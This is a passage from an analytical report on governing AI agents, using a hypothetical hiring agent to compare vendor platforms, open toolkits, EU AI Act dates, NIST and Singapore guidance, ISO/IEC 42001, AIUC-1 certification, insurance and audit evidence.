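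The main advantage of a platform is that the supplier maintains these links, but it may be weaker at managing agents that run elsewhere. Microsoft describes Foundry Control Plane, the part with the inventory, as a way to manage agents on several platforms. Microsoft (2026) also advertises that another product, Agent 365, can show agents built on Amazon's and Google's platforms. But a product that can list an agent can't necessarily stop it. Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), an analyst's comparison of 23 products, warns buyers of this and adds that a shared screen does not prove that the same policy applies everywhere. A buyer can test this by creating a harmless agent on each platform, forbidding one action for all of them, and seeing which agents can still perform it.

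Lock-in is another drawback. If one company supplies the model, guardrails, tests and records, a customer that leaves has to replace them all, possibly within the 60 days before the company retires a model. The customer can reduce this risk by keeping its registry entries, test cases and traces in formats that other software can read.

A company that uses separate tools can cover agents on every cloud and replace one tool at a time. OpenTelemetry and MCP help such tools work together, and Open Policy Agent and Cedar let a company write access rules that several products can apply. *RAI Toolkit*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, describes open-source workflows that combine evaluation, red-teaming and human review in one release process. The toolkit's developers supplied this description, and the OECD has not vetted it.

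Someone at the company has to make the tools work together. For example, Turbot sells a tool that enforces a chosen model version. Its manual, *Azure > AI Foundry > Deployment > Model Version*, warns that the tool and Microsoft's automatic upgrades "will fight each other" unless the customer turns the upgrades off. If the upgrades stay on, the hiring agent could switch back and forth between two models, and the drift monitor would raise alarms without showing why.

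Separate tools also make independent testing easier. A platform's own red-team tool suits developers' daily checks, but its supplier benefits from good results. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. For the hiring agent, someone outside the team that built it should run the release tests, and the grading model should come from a different supplier. People still need to check a sample of its grades, because models from different suppliers also share errors.

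Most companies will probably do best with a mixture of platform tools and separate ones. If nearly all of a company's agents run on one platform, it makes sense to start with that platform's inventory and guardrails. The company should keep the bias analysis, the tests for high-risk agents and the final release decision outside the platform.

#### Gaps in Microsoft's open toolkit

Microsoft also offers the Agent Governance Toolkit, a free, open-source set of controls that works with OpenTelemetry, Open Policy Agent and Cedar. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2026), Microsoft's self-assessment from July, compares the toolkit with 19 areas of NIST's voluntary framework and rates 12 as fully addressed, seven as partly addressed and none as missing. Microsoft states that this is not an audit. "Fully addressed" means that finished code with tests and documentation exists, so the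 ratings do not measure how well the code protects anyone.

The toolkit had no bias detection or fairness measures, a serious gap that the count of zero missing areas also hides. Microsoft lists this gap as high priority, but still rates the area covering effects on individuals and groups as partly addressed, because the toolkit can detect personal data. The toolkit also had no process for testing whether a model's answers are correct. It kept its baselines of normal behaviour only in working memory and lost them when an agent's session ended.

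The hiring company could use the toolkit to block unapproved emails and stop the agent. But the company would need other software to run paired tests, check the rankings and compare the agent's behaviour this month with last month's. Microsoft may have filled some of these gaps since July, so a buyer should check the current version.

### What to adopt first

A firm with three agents can manage them with very little special software, while one with thousands can't rely on people to keep track.

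| | Three agents | Thousands of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | A spreadsheet with a named owner for each agent | Automatic discovery on every platform, with regular reconciliation |
| Identity | A separate account for each agent, with few permissions | A central system that issues short-lived tokens |
| Guardrails | Fixed rules, and a person who approves irreversible actions | A shared policy engine, with classifiers and judges where tests show they help |
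| Red-teaming | A few dozen saved attacks, rerun after every change | Automated attacks on every agent, and specialists for the high-risk ones |
| Bias analysis | Paired tests and selection rates for any agent that affects decisions about people | The same, with a central team and separately stored group data |
| Drift monitoring | Saved traces, fixed test tasks and a weekly reading of sample runs | Scheduled tests and alarms, with stricter limits for higher tiers |

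The small firm should start with accounts, permissions and approvals, because these limit the damage from failures that nobody has predicted. It should also refuse automatic model upgrades and know how to switch each agent off. It can postpone buying a dashboard or a second judge. But if one of its three agents screens job applicants, the firm needs bias tests before launch as much as a large firm does.

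A large firm should first restrict access to its most sensitive systems and find its agents and their owners. ITPro's *Microsoft unveils Foundry overhaul for managing, optimizing AI agents* describes companies that have a thousand agents but do not know who created them or what they cost.

The firm then needs to automate most of its release tests. Suppose 1,000 of its agents use a model that will retire in 60 days, and testing each replacement takes one person a day. With about 42 working days, the firm would need 24 people testing full-time. If software tests the 900 lower-risk agents and people examine the other 100, two or three people can finish in time.

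## What do laws, standards and auditors ask for?

The hiring company set its own thresholds for releasing a new version, but outsiders may also influence how it runs the agent. A government can fine a company for breaking a law but not for ignoring voluntary guidance, though a customer or a court may ask why the company ignored it. For private certification, the company pays an auditor to check it against a published standard. If it passes, it gets a certificate to show customers and insurers.

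The main law on AI is the European Union's AI Act. Voluntary guidance includes the framework in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the Five Eyes agencies' advice on agents, IMDA's framework for Singapore and the ten incident practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October. ISO/IEC 42001, from two international standards bodies, and AIUC-1, from a US insurance start-up, are private standards that offer certification.

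Voluntary standards and guidance can have legal effect. A customer can require an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in a contract, and a Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives a defence to companies that substantially follow NIST's AI risk guidance or a similar recognised framework.

| Text | Standing | Registry | Red-teaming | Guardrails | Bias analysis | Drift monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
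| EU AI Act (high-risk uses) | Law | Demands part: an entry per system in an EU database | Demands part: testing and resistance to attack, by any method | Demands part: human oversight and a way to stop | Demands part: checks of data for bias | Demands |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | Recommends | Recommends security evaluation | Recommends part: a way to deactivate | Recommends | Recommends |
| Five Eyes guidance | Voluntary | Recommends | Recommends | Recommends | Recommends part: watching outputs for signs of bias | Recommends |
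| Singapore's framework, version 1.5 | Voluntary | Recommends part: central tracking of agent identities | Recommends testing before launch | Recommends | Names unfair treatment as a harm | Recommends |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Private certificate | Demands part: records of what each system uses | Omits by name; covers testing in general | Omits by name | Demands part: an assessment of effects on people | Demands, unless the company justifies an exclusion |
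| AIUC-1 | Private certificate | Omits a company-wide inventory | Demands | Demands | Demands part: tests for biased output | Demands part: regular retests |

None of the six texts requires all five tools in full. None sets a limit on the gap between groups of applicants either, although discrimination law still applies to the hiring agent.

### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of high-risk AI, so an agent that ranks applicants almost certainly qualifies. The law covers anyone who puts an AI system into service in the EU, wherever they are based, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

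The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU published the regulation on 24 July, and it took effect on 27 July. The dates below come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

| Date | What applies | Effect on the hiring agent |
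|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices | A tool that read candidates' emotions in video interviews would probably be illegal |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of companies that supply general-purpose models | The supplier must document the model for those who build on it |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency | Applicants must be able to tell that an AI system is writing to them |
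| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring | The duties described below |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | None |

In December 2026, the hiring company must already tell applicants that they are dealing with an AI system, but it has a year before the heavier duties begin.

Those duties depend on the company's role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The hiring company built its agent from a rented model, a prompt and four tools, so it is probably a provider as well as a deployer. If it had bought a finished recruitment agent, the vendor would have to do most of the work, at least until the company substantially modified the agent or changed its purpose.

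A provider must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use, to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and take steps against them. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand. The risk committee's table of blocking results would partly satisfy this requirement. The Act also requires suitable resistance to attacks, including inputs designed to make a model fail. It doesn't mention red-teaming by name for high-risk systems, and a provider could argue that a modest set of security tests is enough.

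The logging duty requires the system to record events automatically, so that people can trace risky situations and monitor how it operates. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months is short for a hiring agent, because a rejected candidate may complain after a year. Data Governance Signal's *AGLedger founder argues AI Act Omnibus delayed Article 12 logging duty* reports vendor founder Michael Cooper's view that the amendments delayed this duty but did not change what it requires.

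The provider must design the system for human oversight, so that people can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The deployer must assign this oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The Act mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, so a deployer would struggle to present a recruiter's approval of 200 rejections in ten minutes as oversight. The deployer must also tell candidates that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them.

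After release, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs, following a written plan, and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The deployer must also monitor the system. The provider's monitoring duty probably has no effect on the hiring agent before December 2027 either. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the amendment postponed the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which define high-risk systems and set most of the duties. The provider's monitoring duty is in a later chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems.

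A system already in use on that date is exempt from most of these rules until someone significantly changes its design. The hiring agent went live in October 2026, but its supplier will eventually replace the model, and the company would be unwise to assume that this won't count as a significant change.

Companies also lack official instructions for complying with the Act. It presumes that a system meets a requirement if the system conforms to a "harmonised standard", a technical standard written at the Commission's request. European Parliament Research reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management, and the rest are still in development. A company that designs its logs now may have to redesign them when the logging standard is published.

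### NIST's framework and the draft of its successor

NIST organises its framework into four functions. Under "govern", the hiring company assigns responsibilities and keeps an inventory of its AI systems. Under "map", it writes down what the agent is for, whom it could harm and which parts come from third parties. Under "measure", it tests the agent for security, bias and reliability, and monitors it in use. Under "manage", it decides what to do about the risks it found, including how to switch the agent off.

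NIST says that these actions are not a checklist, and companies may pick the ones they need. The framework therefore has no pass mark, and NIST doesn't certify anyone against it.

Some of NIST's less quoted recommendations are the most demanding. It recommends that companies regularly assess whether their controls work and, separately, whether their tests and measures are any good. The hiring company would have to check its grader as well as its agent. It should also record the risks it cannot measure, such as how rejected applicants would have performed in the job. It should give affected people a way to report problems and appeal, and use their reports in evaluating the agent. Few of the tools described so far collect anything from applicants.

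On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. The draft keeps the names govern, map, measure and manage, so a company that files its evidence under those headings can probably keep doing so. NIST may still change the text after the comments, so it would be premature for a company to rebuild its controls around the draft.

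### The security agencies' advice and Singapore's framework

The Australian Signals Directorate, its partners and IMDA cannot punish a company for ignoring their guidance on agents. The guidance may still matter after an accident, because a customer's lawyer could ask why the company gave an agent access that five governments had advised against.

The documents suit different readers. The security agencies want companies to manage agents within their existing cyber security programme, because an agent is still software running on a network. At the hiring company, the staff who handle stolen passwords and software flaws should also handle those involving the agent. IMDA divides its advice into limiting risks beforehand, making people accountable, applying technical controls and helping users act responsibly. The last part covers matters that security teams tend to overlook, such as whether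 recruiters who rely on the agent lose the skill to judge a CV without it.

IMDA calls its framework a living document. It published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June, so a supplier's statement that it "follows the Singapore framework" is ambiguous without a version and date.

### ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 and insurance

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for how organisations manage AI. An auditor checks whether the organisation has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as event logs and monitoring in operation. The organisation states which controls it applies and may leave out others if it gives reasons. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter audit each year.

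The company also chooses the certificate's scope. It could certify the team that builds its customer chatbot and leave out recruitment. Anyone relying on a certificate should read the scope statement and the list of excluded controls before drawing conclusions about a particular agent. ISO/IEC 42001 is also not a harmonised standard under the EU Act, so certification doesn't create a presumption that the hiring agent complies with the Act.

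AIUC-1 is narrower and more technical than ISO/IEC 42001. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that arranges insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. Its requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. It requires documents, and also independent testers who attack the agent to try to provoke harmful output, false statements and unsafe tool calls. They must repeat the tests at least every quarter, and the certificate lasts a year. This suits agents better than ISO/IEC 42001's three-year certificate, because a model can change several times in three years.

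An underwriter can use the test results to decide whether to cover an agent, at what premium and with which exclusions. Demand for such cover may grow because some insurers have begun to exclude generative AI from ordinary liability policies. In principle, an insurer also has more reason than a certifier to assess agents strictly, because it must pay claims if it accepts a weak agent, while a certifier is paid whether or not the agent later does damage. This incentive is weaker if the firm that sets the standard passes most of the risk to other insurers.

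Insurance for agents is difficult to price because there are few past claims. Suppose an underwriter has covered 200 certified agents for a year without a claim. By the calculation used earlier for clean red-team results, the true claim rate could be as high as 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5 per cent a year. If an average claim costs $1 million, the expected cost per agent could be anywhere from almost nothing to $15,000 a year. Agents that share a model can also fail together after one bad update, leaving the insurer with many claims at once. A low premium in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe.

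### What an auditor can verify

For the rule that holds every rejection until a recruiter approves it, an auditor might check that the rule exists, that it was switched on, that someone tested it, or that it reduces harm. Each check requires different evidence.

The auditor spends an hour reading the policy and looking at the policy engine's settings, which proves only that the company has the software.

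To confirm that the approval step was switched on, the auditor picks rejections from the past year and checks that each was approved before the email went out. The sample should come from the email service's records rather than the agent's own log. If 5 per cent of rejections went out without approval, a random sample of 60 would miss the problem about 5 per cent of the time. If 1 per cent did, the same sample would miss it 55 per cent of the time, and the auditor would need about 300 rejections to bring that down to 5 per cent.

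To check the testing, the auditor compares the agent version in the red-team report with the version now running and reads some of the traces. A better check is to rerun part of the test with attacks the company has not seen.

Showing that the rule reduces harm is far harder. Recruiters might approve every rejection after three seconds, in which case the company would be following the rule but protecting hardly anyone. The auditor would need to compare outcomes with and without the rule. Suppose unjustified rejections occur in 2 of every 1,000 applications without it and 1 in 1,000 with it. The company would need about 23,500 applications in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, as well as a reliable way to tell which rejections were unjustified. Planting invented candidates who are clearly qualified would take far fewer cases, but it would measure only whether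 recruiters catch obvious mistakes.

| Scheme | Who checks | Exists | Switched on | Tested | Reduces harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | For hiring, the provider itself; authorities can inspect | Yes | Yes, from logs | Yes, mostly the provider's own tests | Only indirectly, through monitoring and incident reports |
| NIST framework | Nobody, unless the company hires someone | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
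| Five Eyes and Singapore guidance | Nobody, unless the company hires someone | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Partly: IMDA recommends auditing whether human oversight stays effective |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An outside certifier | Yes | By sampling records | Checks that the company tests; doesn't attack the agent | Checks that the company evaluates its own performance |
| AIUC-1 | An outside auditor and testers | Yes | Yes | Yes, by attacking the agent | In tests, but not in real outcomes |

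Under the EU Act, the provider of a high-risk recruitment system assesses the system itself and signs a declaration, without an official inspection. An authority can later demand the documents and logs, but whether it does depends on its staff and priorities. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

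Banks face closer scrutiny. The OCC (2026), which supervises US national banks, has written a framework for its examiners on how banks use AI and agents in activities such as lending and fraud detection. It covers each system's permitted use, risk tier, testing, performance monitoring and records, and whether internal auditors challenge the people who run it. If the hiring company were a bank, an examiner could compare the purpose field in its registry with what the agent had done. Examiners also return and can press a bank to fix a weakness, whereas a certifier that is too strict may lose the customer.

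### Evidence, paperwork or fewer agents?

Supporters of these schemes argue that they force companies to back their promises with evidence. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) cites the European AI Board's meeting of 17 September, whose agenda included enforcement priorities, recent incidents and cooperation between inspectors, and concludes that the authorities now want to know which organisations can produce proof on request. Brinsa is a consultant, and an agenda shows what officials discussed rather than what they will enforce. Still, the argument has some force. A company can easily write a policy that recruiters approve all rejections, but if it expects someone to ask for the approvals, it has to record them and may discover that some are missing.

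Critics reply that companies will produce whatever earns the certificate. Microsoft's assessment of its own governance toolkit, described in the last section, recorded no missing areas, although the toolkit had no bias detection. New York's audit law produced few published audits, and nearly all of those had passing ratios. An employer using an agent to screen applicants could likewise have the required risk assessment, log and named overseer while the agent marks down applicants for career breaks, because the employer can meet all three requirements without checking who was rejected.

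*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act places excessive demands on high-risk systems, and that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and only bought time. Excessive demands and empty paperwork can go together, since a small firm with 20 documents to write has less time to read its agent's traces. But the remedy for a hiring agent is surely to drop the documents that nobody uses and keep the tests.

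The critics' argument is strongest against schemes in which the company chooses the scope, writes the tests and pays the assessor. It is weaker against AIUC-1's independent attacks, although developers can learn to pass those too if the testers rarely change them. Any certificate is much more useful to a buyer if the supplier also discloses the version tested, the number of attempts, the failures and the date.

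The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners instead advise companies to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, because security tools for agents still have gaps and the standards are immature. They also advise companies to consider solutions without an agent, including getting rid of low-value processes. For example, a web form that refuses incomplete applications could replace most of the hiring company's emails about missing documents, without the risk of leaking interview notes or the need for red-teaming.

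For the tasks it rules out, this advice is safer than any set of tools, because it removes the risk that an agent will, for example, rank people unfairly. It doesn't replace the tools, and the agencies recommend most of them too, partly because a low-risk agent can become high-risk when someone gives it a new tool. A recruiter who builds a copy of an agent in their spare time is also unlikely to have read the guidance. People aren't always fairer judges either, as the experiments with names on paper CVs showed. IMDA accepts riskier uses if companies manage them, and it argues that people cannot continuously oversee every agent once there are many.

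For hiring, the agencies currently have the stronger argument. The company could let an agent acknowledge applications and check for missing documents, but leave ranking to recruiters until the agent has passed bias tests on the company's own vacancies. An agent limited to those tasks might also fall outside the EU's high-risk rules, which exempt some systems that only perform a narrow procedural task.
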